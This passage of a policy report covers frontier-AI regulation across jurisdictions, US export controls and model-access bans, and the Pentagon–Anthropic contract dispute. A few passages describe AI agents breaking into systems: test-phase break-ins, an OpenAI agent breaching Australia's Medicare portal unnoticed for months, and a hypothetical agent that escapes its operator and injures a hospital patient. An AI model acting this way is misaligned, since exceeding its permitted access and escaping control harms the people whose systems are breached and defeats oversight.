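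It may also lose the argument over whether the law applies. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market, and both break-ins happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. That view has some support, because the Act requires providers to notify the Commission while a model is still in development. But a duty to notify does not make a company liable for a test that goes wrong. If the exemption covers such tests, the law has a large gap at the stage when a new model is least understood.

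Staffing is another limit. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. The Commission wants 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. An open letter in November, which Uuk summarised, pointed out that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them.

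A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can vote by simple majority to alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert lets the Commission use its powers and can lead it to place the model in the upper tier. The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

### South Korea, Japan, California and New York

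The other main laws are newer or lighter than the EU's.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Compute threshold | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model rules | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | 10^25 operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force since January 22, 2026, with at least a year's grace period on fines | 10^26, plus other criteria | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
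| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Fully in force since September 2025 | None | None |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | 10^26 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 | 10^26 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

South Korea's law most resembles Europe's. Developers of covered models must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry. A model must exceed the compute threshold to be covered, but the ministry also considers how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives and rights. When the law took effect, officials said no model yet met all the criteria.

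A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of several size thresholds, such as a million daily users in the country. This gives the ministry someone within the jurisdiction of Korean courts. The fines are far smaller than Europe's, and the ministry can fine a company for failing to manage a model's risks only if the company disobeys an order to fix the problem.

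Japan's AI law has no penalties. It sets up an AI headquarters under the prime minister, calls for a national plan and directs companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials may investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and then give guidance or advice. In January 2026, for example, Reuters reported that the government had asked X to stop its Grok chatbot producing sexualised images of real people. A company that cares about its reputation in Japan may well follow such advice, but ignoring it breaks no rule in this law, so officials would need another statute to force the company to comply.

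California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act relies mostly on publication. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The state's attorney general can seek penalties from a company that breaks its published promises, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers.

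This approach lets companies set their own standards, so a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one. In an early example from February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber risk. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

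New York's legislature originally passed a bill closer to release approval, which would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amended version drops that ban and largely follows California's text, but it keeps a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

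### The federal attempt to override state laws

The Trump administration wants a single national policy and regards the state laws as an obstacle. Under the American constitution, a federal law can override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject, but Congress has to pass it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. An attempt to pre-empt state laws through a defence bill also failed that December.

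Trump then signed an executive order that created a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. The order could not itself repeal those laws. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal attempt to pre-empt state laws since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

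Later proposals offered something in return for suspending state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a House draft that would suspend them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about advanced AI.

A Senate draft in September went much further. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. A single federal statute would replace several sets of reporting duties and give the government the power to approve releases, a legal basis the administration lacked when it acted against Anthropic in June.

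Congress had passed none of these by early December. It has repeatedly refused to override the states, whose laws are taking effect, according to the AFP report *US, China, EU* (eNCA, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November's midterm elections, so supporters of pre-emption will need Democratic votes in 2027 and will probably have to accept federal safety duties in exchange. For now, California's law is binding and New York's is weeks from taking effect.

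### Enforcement under older laws

Governments can investigate AI companies without an AI statute. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios reported that Anthropic warned of significant costs and possible changes to how it designs its models.

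The FTC is relying on its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which covers a company that falsely tells customers its product has certain safeguards. State laws may make such cases easier to bring, because California now requires developers to publish detailed safety statements that an investigator can compare with what they did. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, and normally seeks an order that carries penalties if the company later breaches it. It had announced no findings against either company by early December.

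In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Australia had decided in late 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws, dropping earlier plans for mandatory rules on high-risk AI. Those laws were poorly suited to this case. The privacy statute requires the organisation holding the data to report a breach, but an organisation cannot report a breach it has not noticed. The main computer crime offences depend on what a person intended or knew, which is hard to establish when software does something nobody asked it to do. A duty on the developer to report serious incidents would directly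 address the three-month silence. After the breach, the government began planning tougher rules.

### One model in five jurisdictions

Suppose a company in San Francisco with $50 billion in annual sales trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, above every threshold. The company has signed the EU's code, has two million daily users in South Korea but no office there, and releases the model worldwide in February 2027. In March, an agent running on the model escapes its operator's control and breaks into a hospital network, and a patient is injured as a result.

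- **European Union.** The company notifies the Commission during training, appoints a representative in the EU, prepares its documentation and publishes a summary of the training data. It tests the model, has outsiders test it and sends the AI Office its safety report by the release date. Under the code, it has five days to make a first report of a serious cyberattack and 15 days for a serious injury.
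- **California.** It publishes its framework and, no later than release, a report on the model's uses, limits and risk assessments. Every three months it sends the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from using its models internally. It reports the hospital incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- **New York.** It publishes similar documents and registers with the new oversight office. It has 72 hours to report the incident.
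- **South Korea.** It appoints a local representative, tells users that they are dealing with AI and labels what the model generates. If the ministry decides that the model meets the other criteria, the company also submits its risk assessments and its plan for handling incidents.
- **Japan.** It files nothing. If officials look into the incident, it should cooperate.

The US federal government adds only the nominally voluntary review under Executive Order 14409, and Britain has so far only proposed powers of its own. None of the five laws lets an official delay the February launch because it has not been approved.

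One set of tests and one safety framework, with some rewriting, could satisfy the EU, California and New York, and the incident team would work to the shortest reporting deadline. The penalties differ enormously. The EU could fine this company up to $1.5 billion, while California's maximum fine for a single violation equals about ten minutes of the company's sales.

What a company must report also depends on how the rules define an incident. California counts a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. If the agent had copied the hospital's records and hurt nobody, the company might have had nothing to report in California unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The EU's code would still cover a serious cyberattack. Real break-ins by agents in 2026 mostly resembled this case, in which nobody was hurt.

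### Do these duties drive investment away?

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. They later won a delay to the high-risk rules. Developers have also held back some products from Europe.

The best measurements of how regulation affects developers come from the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect and that the number of new apps fell by half. That is a serious loss, but it fell on small developers for whom a lawyer is a large expense. The duties on frontier models apply to very large companies. Even a compliance team of 100 people at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, about half a percent of what Anthropic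 spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The opposing argument is that companies can plan for written rules. The Commission argues that a single law also spares them from following different rules in each member country. Mistral, which had asked for the pause, signed the code the same month, and most of the leading American developers signed soon afterwards. Anthropic endorsed California's law before it passed. A written duty to report incidents is easier to plan for than a letter like the one the company received in June.

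A rough comparison of Anthropic's office locations suggests that legal duties matter less than the size of the market. Of the first three Asia-Pacific countries where it set up offices, Japan has an AI law without penalties, India has no AI law, and South Korea had already passed one with fines. Anthropic opened its Paris and Munich offices after the AI Act's duties on its models had begun. This doesn't prove that rules attract investment, since all these places have many customers and engineers, and outsiders can't see which offices companies decided not to open.

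The EU's duties depend on where a company sells its model, so a developer that sells in the EU has the same duties whether it opens a new laboratory in Paris or London. It can avoid them only by staying out of the EU market. Strict duties are therefore more likely to make a country lose early access to a product than lose an office.

Governments also have to keep their rules predictable over time. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply on August 2, 2026, and the law postponing them came into force only six days before that. Companies that had bet on a delay were therefore right, while those that had prepared on time had spent the money earlier than they needed to.

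## Rules on which foreign users and governments get access

An importing country can attach legal duties to a model sold in its market, but the developer's home government can stop the sale. For the leading models, that is the US government. It can withhold the chips used to train and run AI models, a model's weights, or access to a model over the internet. The harm to a foreign customer depends on how fast the cut-off takes effect and what the customer still has afterwards.

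### Chips, weights and online access

The United States controls chips through export licences. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones, so the American foreign direct product rule extends these controls to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. A new licence requirement can stop the next shipment within days, but chips already in a data centre keep working for years. A country that lost its supply would fall behind gradually, as others installed newer chips.

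A model's weights are a computer file small enough to fit on a few hard drives. Developers of closed models rarely give customers the file, although cloud companies run copies in data centres abroad to be near users. A government can forbid a developer from sending the file to another country, and a developer can erase copies on servers it controls, but nobody can take back a copy that has been stolen or published.

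Online access can end faster than other forms of access because customers only have permission to send questions to someone else's computer. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and announced that evening that it was switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, the research firm Gartner noted that no government had previously blocked a model that customers were already using. Running the models from a data centre in Toronto would not have helped those customers, because the ban depended on a user's nationality.

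### The tiered chip rule and its abandonment

Five days before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration published a worldwide system for chips and weights, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, runs American export controls. (Its initials are BIS, but it has no connection with the central banks' BIS.)

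The rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners, including every other member of the G7 group of rich democracies, could buy chips almost freely. Countries under arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, remained barred from buying them. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the limits for the large group in between. A company there could import the equivalent of about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year without a licence. Each country was capped at 50,000 for 2025 to 2027, or double that if it signed an agreement with Washington. For comparison, xAI's first data centre in Memphis already held about 100,000 such chips. Large cloud companies could gain trusted status and build more, but could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one of these countries.

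The rule also created an export control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies could not store these weights in embargoed countries, and could send them only to organisations with headquarters in the allied group, under strict security. The rule did not stop foreigners from using such a model online.

The Carnegie Endowment described the rule as a compromise between controlling the technology, promoting American products, and gaining leverage over countries that might side with either Washington or Beijing. India and Israel complained about being in the middle group, and American chip and cloud companies wanted fewer limits on their sales.

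On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the announcement was a press release, which does not repeal a regulation. The rule stayed on the books, unenforced, for 18 months. Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing* reports that the administration withdrew a planned replacement in March 2026. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told the site that existing trade was continuing much as before. But companies struggled to decide whether to build a new data centre in a country that might lose its chip supply a year later. Some held back, while others hurried to build before the policy changed again.

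### The chip rules in December 2026

The administration has loosened some controls and tightened others. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed officials to review applications to sell certain chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming they would be denied. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and Chinese buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

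In May the bureau confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence wherever it operates. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that the partly abandoned diffusion rule had left this unclear.

A Chinese company that could not buy chips for a data centre in Shanghai, for example, could still avoid the controls by renting time on the same chips in Malaysia. The bureau had long held that providing computing power over a network, like remote use of software, was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley.

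The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, largely closes this gap by requiring a licence for the chips themselves if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese ultimate parent. The same applies to companies from Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries. The rule does not declare that renting is an export.

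The rule defines "significant" using total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 is rated at about 15,800. The threshold is 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a developer needs to train a frontier model. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the limit applies to the combined total of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a Chinese customer's computing across several sites. The rule also applies if an owner later puts existing chips to this use, even if that owner had no part in the original export. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

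The November rule also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule and added five countries to those whose buyers generally need a licence.

| Buyer of advanced AI chips | Licence needed in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| British, German or Japanese company | Usually no, unless its data centre provides significant compute to Chinese companies |
| Company in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | Yes, unless it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States |
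| Company in Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates | Yes |
| Chinese company's subsidiary, anywhere | Yes |
| Company in China | Yes, with case-by-case review for some chips |

The exception for American-owned companies in the five added countries means that Amazon, for example, can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian rival can. That makes sense if American owners are less likely to divert chips, but it also favours American companies in markets where governments want domestic ones.

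The US government uses export licences to make deals in the Gulf. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. A GB300 does at least two and a half times the work of an H100, so each company's allowance was larger than the diffusion rule's basic three-year ceiling for a whole country. But buyers are less certain of their next delivery than they would have been under that rule, because officials can attach conditions to a licence or refuse another one. The deals also take time to negotiate. The Biden administration spent months helping to broker one agreement between Microsoft and G42, according to the Carnegie Endowment, which doubted that the departments involved could handle dozens of such negotiations at once.

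The repeal also removed the export category for model weights, which had applied generally above a compute threshold and exempted a list of allies. No published rule now specifically covers the weights of frontier models, but the Commerce Department can still restrict a particular model by private letter to an individual company, as it did in June.

### Exporting the American stack

Alongside these controls, the administration wants other countries to buy American AI. A July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program to offer allies and partners complete systems of chips, data centres, software and models. Companies selected for the programme get faster export-licence reviews, priority for federal credit, help from American diplomats and a coordinated response from government agencies, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*.

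A government that buys the whole package will probably find it harder to leave than one that buys only chips. Alexander Capri of the National University of Singapore told Tom's Hardware that the United States now aimed to make other countries dependent on its technology. If so, the programme is meant to give the United States leverage as well as sales. A government that runs its tax office on an American package has more to lose from a dispute with Washington than one that uses an American chatbot.

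Applications to the programme were due on June 30, 2026, the same day the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. For most of the preceding three weeks, an applicant could not have promised either model to a foreign government.

Pax Silica, a separate American initiative begun in December 2025, is a declaration on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. By July 2026 it included 24 governments, according to *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026). The members promise to cooperate, including through "efforts to partner on strategic stacks", but the declaration does not oblige the United States to keep supplying them. Singapore was one of the first to sign, and less than a year later the November rule put it on the list of countries whose buyers need a licence. Membership may help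 a government make its case in Washington, but it evidently gives no exemption from the licence requirement.

### How allies were treated in 2026

Allied governments first worried about access when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, all American, and the company gave its Mythos model to more than 40 other, unnamed organisations. Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, heard foreign diplomats complain that the project was at first restricted to participants in the United States. Anthropic was already discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials, but it is unclear whether they asked for this restriction.

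The restriction soon eased. On June 2, after several weeks of work with the American government and others, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, would join the project. Early that month Anthropic also offered the EU access to Mythos, after weeks of negotiation. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the EU lost the offer days later, when the Commerce Department imposed its controls.

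According to Anthropic, Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The directive then banned every foreign national from using the model, with no exception for the British officials who had tested it.

G7 leaders met at Évian, France, three days after the ban. Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies, but the administration would not grant one to any G7 country, according to a New York Post report relayed by Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026). An unnamed American official called an exemption "completely illogical" given the purpose of the restrictions. This account depends on anonymous sources, but it is consistent with the government's decision on June 26 to restore access to Mythos 5 for some organisations, all of them American.

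At their summit, G7 leaders discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to the best American models (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*, Reuters). The other members wanted the models partly to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China (The Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*). At a closed lunch, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI, but nothing binding came of it, according to Constantin (2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). The summit's joint statement promised closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI.

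Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset", and that the United States had begun using its AI as a weapon against allies. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was more diplomatic, arguing that Europe and America rely on each other's technology and have connected financial systems, so both benefit if Europeans can safely use the best models, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026).

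The allies regained access to Fable 5 on July 1 along with everyone else, so that model didn't need a trusted-partner scheme. In October Anthropic replaced Glasswing with a three-tier programme that it runs itself, and security teams apply to it.

The disagreement over AISI began in September, when the administration asked developers to let American agencies test new models first and not to share them with the British institute before release. By October 11 it had reversed the decision, according to a Telegraph report covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

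The administration may have wanted American agencies to learn about dangerous abilities before any foreign government did. But Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and AISI's testers can find weaknesses that others miss. Because AISI works by voluntary agreement, the request could do damage without legal force. After June, few developers would have wanted to risk ignoring it.

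### The case for control

The American argument for controls is that an adversary could get the technology through a third country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Tom's Hardware that this problem "is real and it's big". Until November, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad, in addition to those smuggled into China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release on the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a way to promote American technology abroad while stopping others from exploiting it against the United States.

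This argument is strong for chips. Nvidia has 81% of the market for data-centre chips by revenue, and nobody can copy an advanced chip factory in a few months. McGuire said that a country refused American chips would get no AI chips at all, because it has no real Chinese alternative. He may be overstating this, since Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 on Chinese hardware, but few Chinese chips are available for export. But the January decision to consider more sales to China weakens the administration's case. If Chinese access to compute is dangerous enough to justify requiring licences for sales to Brazil and Singapore, the government needs to explain why it is willing to let China buy some of the same chips directly.

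Control over online access is harder to defend. Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model, and the June directive banned a hospital's security team in Leeds while leaving a criminal in Ohio legally free to use Fable 5. The official who called an exemption illogical had a practical point, because Anthropic could not check nationality and so could not have excluded only foreigners or admitted only Britons. But ten days later the government got round this by clearing named organisations along with their foreign staff. It could have offered the same to British or Japanese power companies and chose not to.

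Such a ban also gains little time. Anthropic predicted in early June that many other developers would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. The best open-weight models already trail the best closed ones by no more than that. Chip controls may still slow competitors, but a ban on allied users mostly delays the allies' own defenders.

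### The cost to exports, and the Snowden comparison

Critics argue that the June ban damaged the exports the administration wanted to promote. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, told Axios that removing the best models from all foreign users showed that officials no longer cared about the strategy behind the export programme. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the lesson for buyers was that "it is never a good idea to have one option." Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, thought the ban might be a one-off and that the export programme still had its benefits, but he expected companies to plan for losing part of a system without warning.

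Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary in 2013, compares the ban with Edward Snowden's leaks that year, which revealed how the NSA collected data from American internet companies. President Obama told Americans that the surveillance programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people abroad. European customers looked for local suppliers, and Germany's chancellor called for a European internet. The Obama administration later declassified documents and added safeguards for foreigners, but distrust lasted. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States.

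The two cases are very similar politically. In both, the American government treated allies' citizens as a security problem because they were foreign, and officials considered trade only afterwards. Both also gave a powerful example to European politicians who already wanted less dependence. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, called the Anthropic ban "another wake-up call". Support grew for governments' plans for their own AI, though many of those plans predate the ban.

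After Snowden showed in 2013 that foreigners' data might not be private, a company could respond by encrypting the data or keeping it in Europe. Neither technical step prevents a service from disappearing, which the June ban showed could happen. The remedy for that is a second model, ready to take over. Transparency reports helped repair trust after 2013, but reporting how often Washington withdraws models would not keep a hospital's software running.

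Cloud sales after the Snowden disclosures are another reason to be cautious about predictions of lost sales. Synergy Research Group, which tracks the cloud market, found that European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to about 15% in 2022. Officials had distrusted American companies for years and customers disliked depending on them, but these companies gained most of the lost share because customers found nothing as good.

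This could happen again, because the best models are still American. But switching models is usually easier than moving a company's data and software to another cloud, and a business that has prepared can redirect its requests to a different developer in days. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models, especially open ones, would be an attractive back-up for some uses. The most likely damage to American exporters is therefore that foreign customers keep buying from them but send part of their work elsewhere. Published figures do not yet show whether this has happened. The combined revenue estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic in August does not separate foreign sales, and demand was growing fast enough to hide some lost sales.

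### What an importing country could rely on

In December 2026, an importing country can rely most on the models and chips already inside its borders. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that its agencies have downloaded, and installed chips will keep running. Both lose value as better models and chips come out. Under the November rule, a data-centre owner that starts renting its existing chips to Chinese customers could also need an American licence, even if it buys nothing new.

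Future chip supplies have some legal protection, at least for close allies. Published rules set out who needs a licence, and companies can comment on them. But the US government filed the November rule for public inspection only three days before it took effect, and the comment period began afterwards. A Brazilian company that budgeted in October for a data centre using licence-free chips would have learned in November that the chips now needed a licence.

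Online access has much less protection. No American law guarantees foreigners access to a frontier model, and a customer's contract with the developer does not bind the US government. The Commerce Department could reimpose its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or send a similar letter to another developer. In June a customer could still switch to one of Anthropic's older models, but officials could name more models next time.

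Early testing by AISI depends on developers cooperating and the US government not objecting, and the US government has already changed its position once. The G7 talks did not produce a trusted-partner scheme with published criteria, which would give allies more reliable access, especially if it covered their banks, power companies and testing institutes by name.

Some allies have leverage over the United States. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that Washington needs Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China, and that either could slow its cooperation if it were denied access. The threat is serious, but carrying it out would harm these countries' own security too, because it would help China make better chips. Leicht judged in June that no country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider.

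## Government contracts as reward and punishment

A government can influence a frontier developer without any AI law by being its customer. It can pay the company, clear it for classified work, put conditions in the contract and later withdraw its business. In March 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, went further and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the company from certain government work. No American company had publicly received that label before.

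### What a government customer can give and take away

The direct payments matter least to the firms. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning more than $200 million a day. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1, so it evidently cared more about getting the government to use Claude than about the fee.

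The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). A competitor without such a clearance cannot take on classified projects, however good its model is.

Anthropic earns much more through defence contractors, which build Claude into products they sell to the military, so an order to the contractors hurts it far more than losing its own agreement would. Anthropic told the court that full exclusion would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. Anthropic had reason to estimate high because it was suing the government, but customers were alarmed. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic to ask how the government's actions would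 affect them, and one partner switched to another developer's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Governments can also use contracts to regulate a supplier's conduct. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services within 180 days, according to Rosen in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, a commentary from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. The rule applies to every developer that wants the Pentagon's business, although Congress never voted on it.

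Developers also write rules into contracts. Their usage policies list what customers may not do with a model, and the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's list for about two years.

### How the dispute unfolded

By January 2026, Anthropic had already relaxed its policy for the military to allow offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon platform GenAI.mil, officials told the company to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses".

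Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave up most of the remaining restrictions but kept these two, for different reasons. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, a judgement that could change as the technology does. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law never anticipated. For example, even an agency that promised to obey the law could buy records of people's movements and web browsing, then use a capable model to combine them into a detailed account of someone's life.

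Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not suggest that the model was insecure. But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that it was essential.

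Amodei publicly refused on February 26 and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

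Amazon and Nvidia both sell to the Pentagon. Taken literally, Hegseth's order would have stopped them from supplying Anthropic with computing power and chips. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) called it a "death sentence" for any company that depends on such suppliers.

The two sides still kept negotiating. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The following morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo justified it, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter the same day.

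### What the government's orders barred

The government carried out the blacklisting in four legal steps, though news reports often treat it as one decision. The steps differed greatly in scope, and only the last has survived in court.

| Step | What it barred | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, February 27 | Any use of Anthropic's technology by a federal agency | California court blocked it |
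| Hegseth's public order, February 27 | Any business with Anthropic by any company that supplies the military | California court blocked it; the government conceded that it had no basis in statute |
| Designation under a procurement law of 2010 | Supplying products for national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | California court struck it down on August 27 |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Use of Claude in the Pentagon's information systems, by the department or its contractors | Appeals court in Washington upheld it on September 25 |

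An aircraft maker therefore cannot use Claude in a system it runs for the Pentagon, but the surviving order does not stop it from using Claude to design a passenger jet. Civilian agencies may buy from Anthropic again.

### OpenAI's replacement deal

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" clause but said it had secured limits on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Rosen adds that the model would run only in the cloud and that OpenAI engineers with security clearances would work inside the Pentagon.

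OpenAI's limits appear similar to the two that Anthropic lost its contract over, but they differ partly in who defines them. OpenAI has published only excerpts of its contract. In the excerpt on weapons, the prohibition covers cases where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is an internal policy that the department can change without asking Congress or OpenAI. Anthropic wanted a limit that would still apply if the policy changed.

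Enforcement is another weakness. *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy's commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, found that OpenAI's only remedy for a breach was to end the contract. Anthropic had assumed that it too could end its contract. OpenAI has some practical protection beyond the written terms, because its engineers are on site and it runs the model in a cloud that it can update. But those engineers may not see every classified use.

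The agreement drew immediate criticism, and Altman soon tried to amend it, admitting that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Neither company's terms restricted mass surveillance of foreigners, which Rosen describes as a longstanding worry for America's allies.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, it challenged the two public orders and the designation under the 2010 law. It brought its challenge under the 2018 law in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because only that court can hear such challenges.

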